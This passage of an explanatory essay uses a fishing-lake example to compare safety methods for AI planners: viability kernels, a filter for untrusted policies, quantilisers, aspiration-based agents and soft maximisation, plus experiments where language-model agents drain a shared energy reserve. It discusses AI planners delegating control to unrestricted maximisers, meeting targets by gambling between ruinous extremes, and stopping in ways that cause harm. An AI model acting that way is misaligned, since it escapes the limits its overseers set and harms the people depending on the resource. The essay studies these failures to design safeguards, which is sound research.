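| 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 25 | 30 | 50 |
| 40 | 45 | 80 |
| 50 | 55 | 100 |
| 55 | 60 | Impossible |

To stay in the kernel with a minimum catch of 25 tonnes, the planner must leave at least 25 tonnes in the water. It may catch between 25 and 75 tonnes from a full lake, between 25 and 35 from a stock of 60, and exactly 25 from a stock of 50. A catch of 76 from a full lake takes the next month's stock down to 48, which is outside the kernel, even though the catch leaves nearly five times the amount at which the stock collapses and 48 tonnes can easily supply the next 25. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) warns that checking conditions only at the edge of the acceptable set mostly works in continuous time but fails when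 time moves in steps. In the lake, one month's catch can take the stock from its maximum to a level that can't sustain the minimum catch.

Restricting an impatient planner to the kernel doesn't make it leave a safety margin. With a discount factor of 0.4, the unrestricted planner catches all the fish in the lake at once. The restricted planner catches 75 tonnes in the first month and 25 in every later month, which keeps the stock at exactly 50 tonnes. If disease then kills a single tonne, the guarantee no longer holds.

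Designers can add a margin by requiring a policy that works under every disturbance in a stated range. Viability theorists call this guaranteed viability. If the fish might multiply by only 1.6 in any month, the lake needs 66.7 tonnes of fish instead of 50. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies this approach to a lake beside a farm, and shows states from which even the most severe control can't keep the system within its limits.

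### The safe operating space

Environmental scientists apply a similar idea to the whole planet. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed planetary boundaries, limits on quantities such as carbon in the atmosphere. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) explains that the boundaries together define a "safe operating space" that resembles the Holocene, the relatively stable period since the last ice age. The economist Kate Raworth added social minimums, which make the space "safe and just".

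Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, argue that such a space must also reflect how the system changes over time and what people can do to steer it. The usual boundaries are thresholds for separate indicators and take little account of these dynamics. In a simple model of the carbon cycle, some states respected every limit on carbon in the air, sea and land, yet a temporary breach was unavoidable even if people halved the rate at which they took carbon from the land. The parameters were chosen fairly arbitrarily, so the model shows that such states are possible but doesn't show whether the Earth is in one.

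The classification separates what happens by default from what happens under management. Suppose a standing order lets the households catch 30 tonnes a month whenever the planner gives no instructions. With a minimum catch of 25 tonnes, the lake then has five regions.

| Stock in tonnes | Region | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | Shelter | The standing order feeds everyone for ever |
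| 50 to 60 | Glade | The planner must cut the catch for a time, but nobody goes hungry |
| 30 to 50 | Sunny upstream | Everyone can eat this month, but a hungry month is unavoidable |
| 5 to 30 | Dark upstream | Households go hungry now, but the lake can recover |
| Below 5 | Trench | The fishery is over |

The manageable region consists of the states from which management can prevent hunger for ever. In this example it is the shelter and the glade, which together match the viability kernel except at its edge. Heitzig and colleagues leave out edge states, such as a stock of exactly 50, because the smallest disturbance could push the system out of the kernel. They suggest reserving the name "safe and just operating space" for the shelters, where no further large-scale management is needed. For the lake, that would put the boundary at 60 tonnes instead of 30.

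In the two upstream regions below 50 tonnes, acting early makes the cut in catch needed for recovery much smaller. At 49 tonnes, the planner can return to the kernel by catching 24 tonnes instead of 25 for one month. If it waits until the stock is 18 tonnes, it must catch nothing for a month and then at most 11 tonnes in the next. The total shortfall rises from 1 tonne to 39. A rule that never allowed a catch below 25 tonnes would forbid the early 1-tonne cut and so make the larger cuts necessary later.

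Heitzig and colleagues describe a harder choice, which they call the lake dilemma after a type of region on their map. People can stay within the limits for ever if they keep managing the system, or they can breach the limits temporarily to reach a shelter, where they can stop managing it. The impatient planner's stock of exactly 50 is a borderline case. It feeds everyone as long as the planner keeps working, but reaching the shelter would require at least one month below the minimum catch. Heitzig and colleagues also describe "backwaters", where people can keep conditions acceptable through management but cannot reach a shelter. Their example is a "machine world" in which people control nature in every detail and can never stop.

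Such maps are hard to compute. Kittel and colleagues automated the classification with an algorithm that divides the range of possible states into small cells. They tested it on a model with three variables: atmospheric carbon, economic output and knowledge about renewable energy. If each variable is divided into 100 steps, three variables give a million cells and ten give 10²⁰, and describing a whole society would take far more than ten variables.

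### A policy that is provably close to the best

Berdoz and Wattenhofer test actions one at a time, which avoids mapping every state. In their framework, the social Markov decision process, the states describe the people and their environment, and the actions are those delegated to the AI system. The reward after each action is a power mean, such as the plain average, of everyone's utilities in the new state.

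The value of a policy is the expected discounted total of these rewards. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, values lie between 0 and 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Berdoz and Wattenhofer define an aligned system as one that always maximises this value. They call a policy probably approximately aligned if, in any given state, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that its value is within ε of the highest attainable.

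To choose an action, such a policy uses a world model to draw random samples of what might follow. It asks a random group of people to rate the imagined societies, repeats the process from each of those for a fixed number of steps, and picks the action with the highest estimated value. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a policy of this kind exists if, for every state and action, the KL divergence of the true probabilities from the model's is below

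ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8R²),

where R is the range of possible values. To come within 1 unit of the best when the range is 10, the divergence must be below 0.0001/800, or 1.25 in ten million.

Suppose the only uncertainty at the lake is whether a month will be bad, which happens 10% of the time. The model's estimate of that probability would have to be correct to within about 0.015 percentage points. A planner that counted bad months would need about four million months of records to make its typical error that small. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy with a less accurate model might still do well, though this theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

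The calculation is also infeasible. Even with a perfect model, only two possible actions and a δ of 5%, the theorem's settings require the policy to look 64 steps ahead and draw tens of billions of samples at each branch, for a total of more than 10⁶⁹⁰ simulated states. Berdoz and Wattenhofer aimed to prove that such a policy exists, not that it is efficient. They acknowledge that it requires a lot of computation when ε is small, and they think it unlikely that such policies could be a primary tool for social decisions.

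### A filter for an untrusted policy

They therefore propose a weaker standard for checking decisions made by another system, such as one built on a language model. A policy is safe in their sense if, after any action it might take, the expected value of the best possible continuation is at least a chosen level ω. Like the viability kernel, this standard tests whether a good future remains available, but it measures that future by its total value, whereas the kernel requires the limits to be met in every later month.

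At the lake, suppose a household's utility rises evenly from 0 with no fish to 1 with 10 tonnes and then stays at 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best continuations after various catches from a full lake are:

| Catch | Next month's stock | Can the lake then supply 25 tonnes every month? | Value of the best continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | Yes | 10 |
| 75 | 50 | Yes, with no margin | 9.0 |
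| 76 | 48 | No | 8.9 |
| 95 | 10 | No | 7.0 |
| 96 | 0 | No | 0 |

Any ω above 0 and up to about 7 rules out a catch of 96 tonnes and allows one of 95. Designers can therefore prevent permanent collapse without choosing ω precisely. But the continuation worth 7.0 leaves every household without fish for three months while the stock recovers. To rule out such a shortage with ω alone, designers would have to set ω close to 9, where it gives the same limit as the kernel.

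The filter can't observe the value of the best continuation directly, so it uses the estimated total value of the action, Q. This is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the continuation. If the immediate reward were known, an action would be safe whenever Q was at least γω plus that reward. Berdoz and Wattenhofer replace the unknown reward with the highest possible utility, U, and add an allowance α for errors in the estimate. The filter approves an action only if

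Q ≥ γω + U + α.

With ω = 5, γ = 0.9 and U = 1, the threshold is 5.5 + α. For small divergences, errors in the world model contribute 2√(d/2)/(1 − γ)² to α, where d is the largest divergence for any state and action.

| Largest divergence d | Added to the threshold | Threshold with ω = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 0.0001 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| 0.001 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 19.6 |

No action can be worth more than 10, so the filter blocks every action at a divergence of 0.01. Above a divergence of about 0.004, it blocks every action however low ω is. In an earlier example, a model that gives a bad month a probability of 4% instead of 10% has a divergence of 0.034, which adds 26 to the threshold.

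A higher discount factor makes the filter even stricter. At a discount factor of 0.99, values can reach 100, but a divergence of 0.0001 adds an allowance of 141. The allowance grows so quickly because it covers the worst possible error at every future step. A real model's errors might partly cancel, so the filter may block many safe actions.

The rest of α covers the limited number of samples and steps. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee holds for any number of either, but using few makes α large, so the filter approves little or nothing. With a perfect model, two actions and ω at 5, the filter must simulate at least 15 steps ahead and sample more than 10⁹⁰ states before it can approve anything. A method that exploited the structure of a particular problem might need far fewer, and the lake's rules are simple enough that it would need no sampling at all.

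After the filter identifies the safe actions, it must rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. The paper's formula for this (equation 10) appears to contain a mistake. It divides each safe action's probability by 1 − Π, where Π is the total probability that the original policy gives to the safe actions, but it should divide by Π. Suppose a policy picks plan A with probability 60%, B with 20% and C with 20%, and only A and B are safe. Dividing by 0.2 gives A a probability of 300% and B 100%, while dividing by 0.8 gives 75% and 25%. The mistake doesn't affect the safety proof, which depends only on which actions remain possible, but anyone who implements the filter needs the corrected formula.

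### How many people to ask

The filter requires an estimate of how good each imagined society would be, and nobody can ask a whole population about millions of them. A small random sample is enough to estimate average utility. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, Berdoz and Wattenhofer's bound implies that sampling about 740 people gives an average within 0.05 of the true one with 95% probability. The required sample size is practically the same for a million people as for eight billion. Multiplying the average by the population size gives an equally reliable estimate of the sum, relative to its range.

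A population's minimum welfare can depend on a single person. In a population of a million, a random sample of 740 misses the worst-off person 99.93% of the time, and if everyone else is doing well, the sample will then show no one badly off. To have a 95% chance of including that person, the sample must contain 950,000 people. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore exclude the minimum from their main theorems.

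Power means between the average and the minimum are allowed, but they can require much larger samples. A few very low utilities can sharply lower the geometric mean, for example, so the bound on sample size rises to about 17,000 people if the lowest possible utility is 0.01.

Average utility, the easiest welfare measure to estimate, gives the worst-off no special protection. If four households have a utility of 1 and the fifth has 0, the average is 0.8. If this continues forever, its value is 8, well above an ω of 5. Designers who want to protect each household could check deliveries of fish directly instead of inferring hunger from a survey.

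The sampling bound also assumes that people's ratings are correct, although respondents have to judge entire societies that don't yet exist. The allowance α doesn't include errors that respondents share.

### Risks that the guarantee permits

The safety standard applies to an average over possible outcomes, so it can allow a serious gamble. Suppose an action feeds everyone well this month and then leads, with equal probability, to ruin, worth 0, or to the best possible state, worth 10. The expected continuation is worth 5, so with ω at 5 and a perfect model, the action barely passes. If the system survives, it may take the same gamble again, and the chance of surviving ten of them is about one in a thousand. Setting ω at 9 reduces the permitted chance of ruin to 10% per gamble, but ruin is still likely within a year if the system gambles every month. Designers could instead require a very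 high probability that the next state has a good continuation, which would be a chance constraint on recoverability.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer also assume that the population and its preferences never change. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover a planner that influences how many people are born, or one that raises satisfaction by getting people used to less. They acknowledge that preferences may change, but say it isn't clear how to model this. The assumption is more plausible when planning next month's catch than when choosing a policy whose effects last for decades.

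The most serious practical difficulty is that nobody knows the model's error. Measuring it exactly would require the true probabilities, which would make the model unnecessary. Suppose the world model omits the rule that a stock of fewer than 5 tonnes can't recover. After a catch of 96 tonnes from a full lake, it predicts that the remaining 4 tonnes will double to 8, from which the best continuation would be worth 6.8, so the action's estimated value is 7.1. If the designers believe that the divergence is 0.0001, the threshold is 6.9 before any allowance for sampling, and the filter can approve the catch even though it would end the fishery.

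The true divergence in this case is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to what happens. The designers could discover this by fishing the lake down to 4 tonnes, but that would destroy what they are trying to protect. Records of other collapsed fisheries might help. Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest using a conservative estimate of the model's accuracy, but such an estimate can easily exceed 0.004, and then the filter blocks every action.

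### When the system refuses to act

If no action passes, the system stops operating. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say that, with high probability, society is then not in a destructive state, one from which even the best policy can't reach ω. Their definition doesn't fully support this, since an earlier action may have passed on its average outcome and still turned out badly. The filter may also have stopped the system because the world model is poor, in which case the stop is little evidence of the lake's condition.

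If the state isn't destructive, some good policy exists, but doing nothing may not be that policy. Suppose the planner stops when the stock is 55 tonnes, inside the viability kernel, and the standing order of 30 tonnes takes effect. The stock at the start of the next three months is 50, 40 and 20 tonnes, and the households then catch the last fish. If someone had kept the catch at 25 tonnes, the lake would have refilled with fish.

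In Heitzig and colleagues' terms, stopping is safe only in a shelter, while the filter at best keeps the system in states that somebody could still manage well. Designers therefore need to treat stopping as an action with consequences and test it like any other. They may also be able to change what happens by default. If the standing order were 25 tonnes instead of 30, any stock of 50 or more would hold steady or grow, so barring disease or bad months, the planner could stop anywhere in the kernel without endangering the fishery.

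## Limiting how strongly the system optimises

A planner that searches hard for the highest score tends to find the plans whose scores are most inflated by error. Designers can leave the score as it is and weaken the search instead, using one of three decision rules. A quantiliser picks at random from the top-scoring part of a trusted set of plans. An aspiration-based agent aims for a score within a target range. Soft maximisation makes higher-scoring plans more probable without making the top-scoring one certain.

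### A random choice among the best ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser in 2015. It needs a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability and has an average result the designers can accept. MIRI's summary of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), suggests using the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

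Suppose human managers with a full lake would choose catches as shown in the second column below. The impatient planner, which has a discount factor of 0.4, ranks these six catches from smallest to largest.

| Catch in tonnes | Trusted distribution | Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | Quantiliser, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 9% | 90% | 0 |
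| 60 | 0.99% | 9.9% | 99% |
| 96 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A maximiser choosing among the same catches would take 96 tonnes and end the fishery. With q set to 0.01, the quantiliser makes the same choice 1% of the time.

### Why expected harm rises at most 1/q times

Let P(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The quantiliser drops everything outside the top fraction q and multiplies what remains by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the score leaves out, where c(a) is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

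Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)c(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01. If one in 10,000 plans drawn from the trusted distribution is ruinous, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of picking a ruinous plan each time it chooses. The designers don't need to know which plans are ruinous or why.

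No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score than a quantiliser. A rule that made any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action. Every rule that keeps the guarantee must therefore stay within this limit for every action. The highest expected score within the limit comes from giving actions the maximum probability allowed, starting with the highest-scoring ones, as a quantiliser does. *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, since chatbot training already includes a penalty for drifting from a reference policy.

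The drift penalty gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantiliser does. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed scores, a policy made one kind of output about ten trillion times as likely as before, with a divergence of only 0.0003. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 could have made it at most 100 times as likely.

An easy way to approximate a quantiliser is to draw N actions from the trusted distribution and take the best. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, so its probability is at most N times what it was under the trusted distribution. Taking the best of 100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantiliser with q at 0.01. It performs slightly worse, with the chosen action on average at the 99.0th percentile of the trusted distribution, against the 99.5th for the quantiliser. Sampling takes a lot of computation when q is very small, and building the rule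 into a trained system is harder still. A comment in a discussion of risk-averse AI systems published by Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantiliser an open problem.

### Many decisions in a row

The bound applies to a single decision, and the risk accumulates over many. A planner that makes 100 independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of ruin, has a 63% chance of ruin overall. Setting q to 0.1 lowers this to 9.5%. Sampling directly from the trusted distribution still carries a 1% chance of ruin over 100 decisions, so designers who can accept no more than that cannot quantilise.

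A quantiliser can multiply harm by more than 1/q when the harm comes from a combination of decisions. In the lake example, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 catches at least 60 tonnes in the first month, and if any fish remain, the stock is 80 tonnes the next month. If it uses the same trusted distribution again, it catches at least 60 more. The third month then begins with at most 40 tonnes, too few to keep supplying 25 tonnes a month. Human managers who chose independently each month would catch this much in both months once in 10,000 times. The quantiliser does it every time, so the harm rises by a factor of 1/q² instead of 1/q.

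MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One remedy is to rank complete plans covering all the months and draw from the best fraction q. The original bound then covers the whole period, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of months.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids this explosion by assuming that the unknown harm is a penalty in the reward function that adds up step by step. An algorithm can then find the best policy in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With ordinary discounting, the policy can also be the same in every period and depend only on the current state. At the lake, the penalty could cover low stocks, because the state records them. It couldn't cover a riot that breaks out after three cuts in a row unless the state also recorded past cuts.

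### Where a trusted distribution comes from

MIRI concedes that quantilisers depend strongly on the choice of the distribution of actions they sample from. Nobody has ever set fishing limits for every lake in the world, so a planner with that job has no human record to imitate.

Designers could train a model to predict what a sensible person would do in the planner's position. Any error in how often the model predicts rare plans is then multiplied by 1/q. If ruinous plans make up one in 1,000 of its predictions instead of one in 10,000, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 may choose a ruinous plan 10% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the model predicts ruinous plans no more than once in 10,000, the designers would have to examine about 30,000 of its predictions without finding a ruinous plan, and they would have to be able to recognise one.

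They could instead scale up decisions that people make locally. Suppose 10,000 managers run one lake each, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of ruining it in a given month. On average, they lose one lake that month. If a planner draws a single plan from the same distribution and applies it everywhere, the expected loss is still one lake, but either every lake is ruined or none is. With q at 0.01, the chance of losing every lake at once can reach 1%. Drawing a separate plan for each lake avoids this shared failure but brings back the problem of harmful combinations.

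Large benefits can also hide large harms in a trusted distribution. Suppose half of a manager's ordinary decisions unforeseeably do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm, so the effects cancel out on average. A quantiliser with q at 0.5 could choose only from the harmful half, for an expected harm of 1,000. The bound still holds, because the harm alone averages 500 under the trusted distribution, but it permits serious harm. MIRI lists such cases, in which ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, as a second weakness of the method.

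Taylor partly addresses the problem of scale by requiring low impact only in a restricted domain. For the lake, the planner might quantilise the total catch but freely optimise how it divides the fish. This helps if the designers know which domain contains the danger.

### What a smaller q buys

Raising q means giving up some welfare, and how much can be calculated if scores under the trusted distribution are normally distributed. Gains in the table are in standard deviations of that distribution. The calculation assumes that one plan in 10,000 is ruinous and that a ruinous plan causes a loss of 1,000 standard deviations.

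| q | Average gain in score | Largest expected loss from ruin | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 100 | −96.6 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible harm by ten, but the first adds 1.75 standard deviations to the score, the second 0.92 and the third 0.70. The best q here is about 0.2. A designer who feared ruin less could choose a smaller q, but the gains would still shrink with each cut. Part of the top plan's measured lead is error, so much of the welfare that a quantiliser appears to give up may never have been available.

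### Satisficers that build maximisers

A satisficer accepts any action that reaches a stated level of expected utility. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea to describe how people choose when searching for the best option takes too much effort. Satisficing is a weak safeguard because it still allows the action with the highest expected utility. For example, if the planner must catch at least 40 tonnes, it can still choose to catch 96.

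The satisficer may also reach its target by building a maximiser or handing the job to one. MIRI replies that maximising is an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilise. If only one human manager in a million would hand the lake to an unrestricted maximiser, a quantiliser with q set to 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any decision.

The reply depends on delegation being rare, which may change. If managers commonly use optimising software, the trusted distribution will include handing control to it. Once 1% of managers would hand the lake over to such software, and doing so scores highest, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 will always do the same. Designers would have to remove such actions from the distribution manually, which requires them to recognise a maximiser in all its forms.

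### Target ranges instead of maxima

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives its agents aspirations, which are ranges that certain quantities should fall into, and drops the assumption that more is better. For example, a system managing the climate might have to hold warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, instead of maximising some function of temperature and GDP. A satisficer still has an objective to increase, but stops before reaching the maximum.

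Many everyday tasks have this form. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, an article in a series by the project, describes a household that eats 21 apples a week and wants a reserve of five. If it has two apples left, its robot should buy 24, and buying 500 would be a failure.

Suppose the target for the lake is a catch of 38 to 44 tonnes a month. If the fish multiply by only 1.8 instead of doubling, a full lake can still supply 44.4 tonnes a month for ever, so any catch in the target range would be sustainable despite that error. The households would get 12% to 24% less fish than the 50 tonnes a month that a perfectly understood lake could supply.

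*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the idea to several quantities at once. An aspiration set is then a region of acceptable combinations. The region must be convex, meaning any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. The paper's example is an order for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The agent never merges the quantities into a single score, because the region already defines which trade-offs are acceptable.

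### Passing a target from one step to the next

Before acting, the agent calculates which expected totals are attainable from each state and after each action. In each state it then chooses an action, works out how much of the target remains, and uses that remainder as the target for the next state.

Chance complicates the last step. Suppose the planner must catch 76 to 88 tonnes over two months, and there is a 10% chance that disease will leave the lake with 50 tonnes at the start of the second month instead of 100. The planner catches 41 tonnes in the first month, so it needs 35 to 47 in the second, a range with a midpoint of 41. The most it could catch in the second month is 95 tonnes on average, and 41 is 43.2% of that. It therefore aims for 43.2% of whatever the lake turns out to hold, and keeps its target range the same width around that point.

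| Second month | Tonnes in the lake | Middle of the new target | New target range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 100 | 43.2 | 37.2 to 49.2 |
| Disease | 50 | 21.6 | 15.6 to 27.6 |

The two ranges, weighted by their probabilities, again average 35 to 47. After bad luck the planner lowers its target, whereas under a fixed quota it would keep taking 41 tonnes from half as many fish. If a range extends beyond what is attainable, the planner shrinks it to fit.

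With several quantities, the set of attainable combinations can have a complicated shape, so Dima and colleagues replace it with a simpler one. For d quantities, they find d + 1 reference policies whose expected results surround a point in the target region. With two quantities, such as the catch and the fish left in the water, the expected results of three policies form a triangle, and the agent can reach any point in it by mixing the policies. The researchers prove that the expected totals will fall within the target region if the world model is correct and the initial target is attainable. The computation needed for planning grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, but their estimate of the computation needed to find the reference policies is supported only by numerical experiments, not a proof.

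The proof assumes a finite world that never returns to an earlier state. A designer can meet this assumption by giving the planner a deadline and including the current month in the state, but the planner then doesn't account for what happens to the lake after the last month. In the example above, it could leave the lake nearly empty at the end if its target allowed that, so the designer needs to set a separate target for the fish remaining at the deadline.

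### A target met on average

The guarantee applies to expected totals, which a planner can bring into range by choosing at random between extremes. If it catches all 100 tonnes with probability 41% and nothing otherwise, the expected catch in the first month is 41 tonnes, the midpoint of the target. *Aspiration based designs 2* describes the same danger in a system told to restore the pre-industrial climate, which could choose at random, with carefully calculated odds, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

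The algorithm in the series is designed to avoid this by choosing intermediate actions where possible. When no single action fits the target, it picks one that falls short and one that overshoots, and mixes them in proportions that meet the target.

Designers can rule out the gamble more directly by treating collapse as another quantity, equal to 1 if the fishery ends and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is the probability of collapse. Dima and colleagues allow targets for such events, so the planner might have to keep this probability between 0 and 0.001. The target then works like the chance constraints described earlier and, like them, depends on an accurate world model.

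### Using the remaining freedom

Many policies can meet a target range, whereas usually only one or a few reach a maximum. Dima and colleagues use this freedom to prefer safer policies. Among the criteria they suggest are:

- *Low variance.* The totals should not depend too much on luck.
- *Closeness to a default policy*, such as one learned from people doing similar work.
- *Low disordering potential.* The agent should avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether on purpose or through a fault. A planner that has gained control of a dam upstream scores badly here even if it never opens the gates.

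A criterion that covers only the next step can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Suppose the planner must catch at least 114 tonnes over three months and, to protect the lake, always takes the smallest catch that keeps the target attainable. It catches nothing in the first month and 14 tonnes in the second, so in the third it must take all 100 tonnes, which ends the fishery. Dima and colleagues distinguish such short-sighted criteria from farsighted ones, which the agent must calculate over all the steps that follow. In this example, separate monthly targets would also have saved the fishery.

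They advise against strictly minimising any of these criteria, since a safety score can be as flawed as any other objective. They prefer to make safer actions more likely while leaving some randomness, arguing that a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Whether that is true depends on how common harmful actions are. For example, a catch chosen uniformly at random from 0 to 100 tonnes would end the fishery 5% of the time.

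Targets make delegating to a maximiser less attractive but don't rule it out. A maximiser that caught 50 tonnes would miss the target, but a planner could still meet it on average, at 41 tonnes, by handing the lake to the maximiser 82% of the time and otherwise catching nothing. A criterion against giving control to other systems could discourage this.

The target may also be wrong. If the fish multiply by only 1.6 every month, a planner that starts with a full lake and takes 38 tonnes a month, the least its target allows, can do so for nine months, and in the tenth only 9.7 tonnes are left. An aspiration protects the lake only if the target lies inside the safe region, so somebody has to work out where that region is. A planner that updates its model of the lake would detect the decline after a few months. It could then report that the target had become unattainable, provided its designers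 had told it to do so instead of catching the remaining fish.

### Making better actions more likely

Soft maximisation gives every action some chance and makes actions with higher scores more likely. In its usual form,

probability of a = p(a) × e^(β × s(a)) / Z,

where s(a) is the action's score, p(a) is its starting weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The starting weights can all be equal, or they can come from a trusted distribution. The parameter β sets how strongly the system optimises. At β = 0 it ignores the scores, and as β grows it approaches a maximiser. With equal starting weights, the rule achieves the best possible balance between a high average score and unpredictability, and β sets the exchange rate between them. With trusted weights, it balances the score against divergence from the trusted distribution. This is the policy that the drift penalty in chatbot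 training aims for, with the strength of the penalty equal to 1/β. Heitzig and Potham's system for increasing human power also uses a soft rule to choose its actions.

With a discount factor of 0.4, the six catches in the first table score 70, 80, 85, 90, 92 and 96. The catch of 96 tonnes, which ends the fishery, has these probabilities:

| β | Equal starting weights | Trusted starting weights |
|---|---|---|
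| 0 | 17% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 98% | 20% |

With equal weights, the rule is dangerous at every setting. Its results also depend on how the designers list the actions. If they listed the 96-tonne catch ten times, once for each of ten boats, its total probability at β = 0 would rise from 17% to 67%.

Trusted weights help much more, but they provide no bound if scores can be arbitrarily high. Suppose an error in the planner's calculations gives the 96-tonne catch a score of 200. With β at 0.1, its probability rises from 0.04% to 93%. A quantiliser would be unaffected, because it uses only the ranking and this catch already ranked first. The soft rule would also become a maximiser in practice if the planner measured fish in kilograms without adjusting β, because every score would be 1,000 times larger.

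Limiting the range of scores restores a guarantee. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most R, no action can become more than e^(βR) times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. The six scores span a range of 26, so at β = 0.1 the limit is a factor of 13.5. Setting β to 0.18 would give roughly the same guarantee as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. The soft rule's guarantee depends on the range of scores, but unlike a quantiliser, the rule distinguishes a slightly better plan from a much better one.

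### When others optimise harder

If a second fleet fishes the same lake, the first planner's restraint may leave more fish for the second. After the first fleet catches 41 tonnes, 59 remain, and an impatient maximiser running the second fleet would take them all. Limiting one AI system doesn't reduce the risk from others, and a developer whose system stops at "good enough" may lose customers to one whose system keeps optimising.

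This pressure is weaker than it looks when the winner's advantage is largely measurement error, or when customers have no use for more, as with the apples. It is strong in fishing, trading and war, where one side's extra effort comes at the other's expense. A rule for every fleet would remove the advantage, but inspectors would struggle to enforce a rule about how planners choose, because a single catch of 60 tonnes could come from a maximiser, a quantiliser or a careless manager. A cap on the total catch would be much easier to check.

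## Experiments with AI systems that manage shared resources and several needs

In GovSim, the 2024 fishing simulation behind the lake example, each agent pursues only its own catch. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) notes that most GovSim groups failed to preserve their resource. It reports a new experiment on when overuse begins and whether the agents could have avoided it.

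### Four households and an energy reserve

In this experiment, four households share an electricity reserve that can hold 60 kWh and starts half full. Each household has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and needs 10 kWh at night, though it can switch off up to 3 kWh of that use. It can store the surplus in its own battery or put it into the reserve. After using a day's stored surplus, each household still lacks 2.75 kWh, so the four together need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. If the reserve runs short, each household gets the same proportion of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price.

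Each day the reserve regrows by rS(1 − S/K), where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity and r sets the speed. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full and stops when it is empty. Heavy use slowly reduces the capacity. The researchers changed r to set the peak regrowth above, exactly at or below the 11 kWh that the households need. In a further condition, they raised the need to 16.2 kWh and made regrowth faster.

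A language model makes the decisions for each household. Its instructions are to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasts. They include a warning that drawing heavily on the reserve lowers its future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or to cooperate. The agents cannot communicate. Each sees the current state of the reserve and of its own household, with no record of earlier rounds.

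The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, using four copies of the same model in each run. They ran each model ten times in each of six conditions, for a total of 180 runs. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but the researchers did not tell the agents this.

The reserve gap measures overuse. Each night's gap is the percentage by which the reserve falls short of half its capacity, or zero if the reserve is at least half full. The gap for a run is the average over all 24 nights. If the reserve ended each of the first 12 nights half full and each of the other 12 a quarter full, the gap for the run would be 25%.

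| Peak regrowth | Households' need | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 11 kWh | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 11 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |
| 13.5 kWh | 16.2 kWh | 63% | 63% | 72% |

Overuse began when the households needed more than the reserve could regrow. In each of the three scarce conditions, all ten of a model's runs had a larger gap than any of its ten runs in which regrowth and need were both 11 kWh. If scarcity made no difference, the probability of a separation this complete would be about one in 185,000.

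When peak regrowth was 9.17 kWh, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs. As a result, at least 93% of the energy that households had to buy from the grid was bought in the second half of the run.

### How little restraint the reserve needed

The agents could have kept the reserve going with a small cut in energy use, since its regrowth peaked at 9.17 kWh. Wear would eventually lower that peak to about 8.9 kWh, so the four households would have to go without 2.1 kWh a night, or just over half a kilowatt-hour each. Once the reserve is empty, each household has to replace or go without 2.75 kWh a night, about five times that shortfall.

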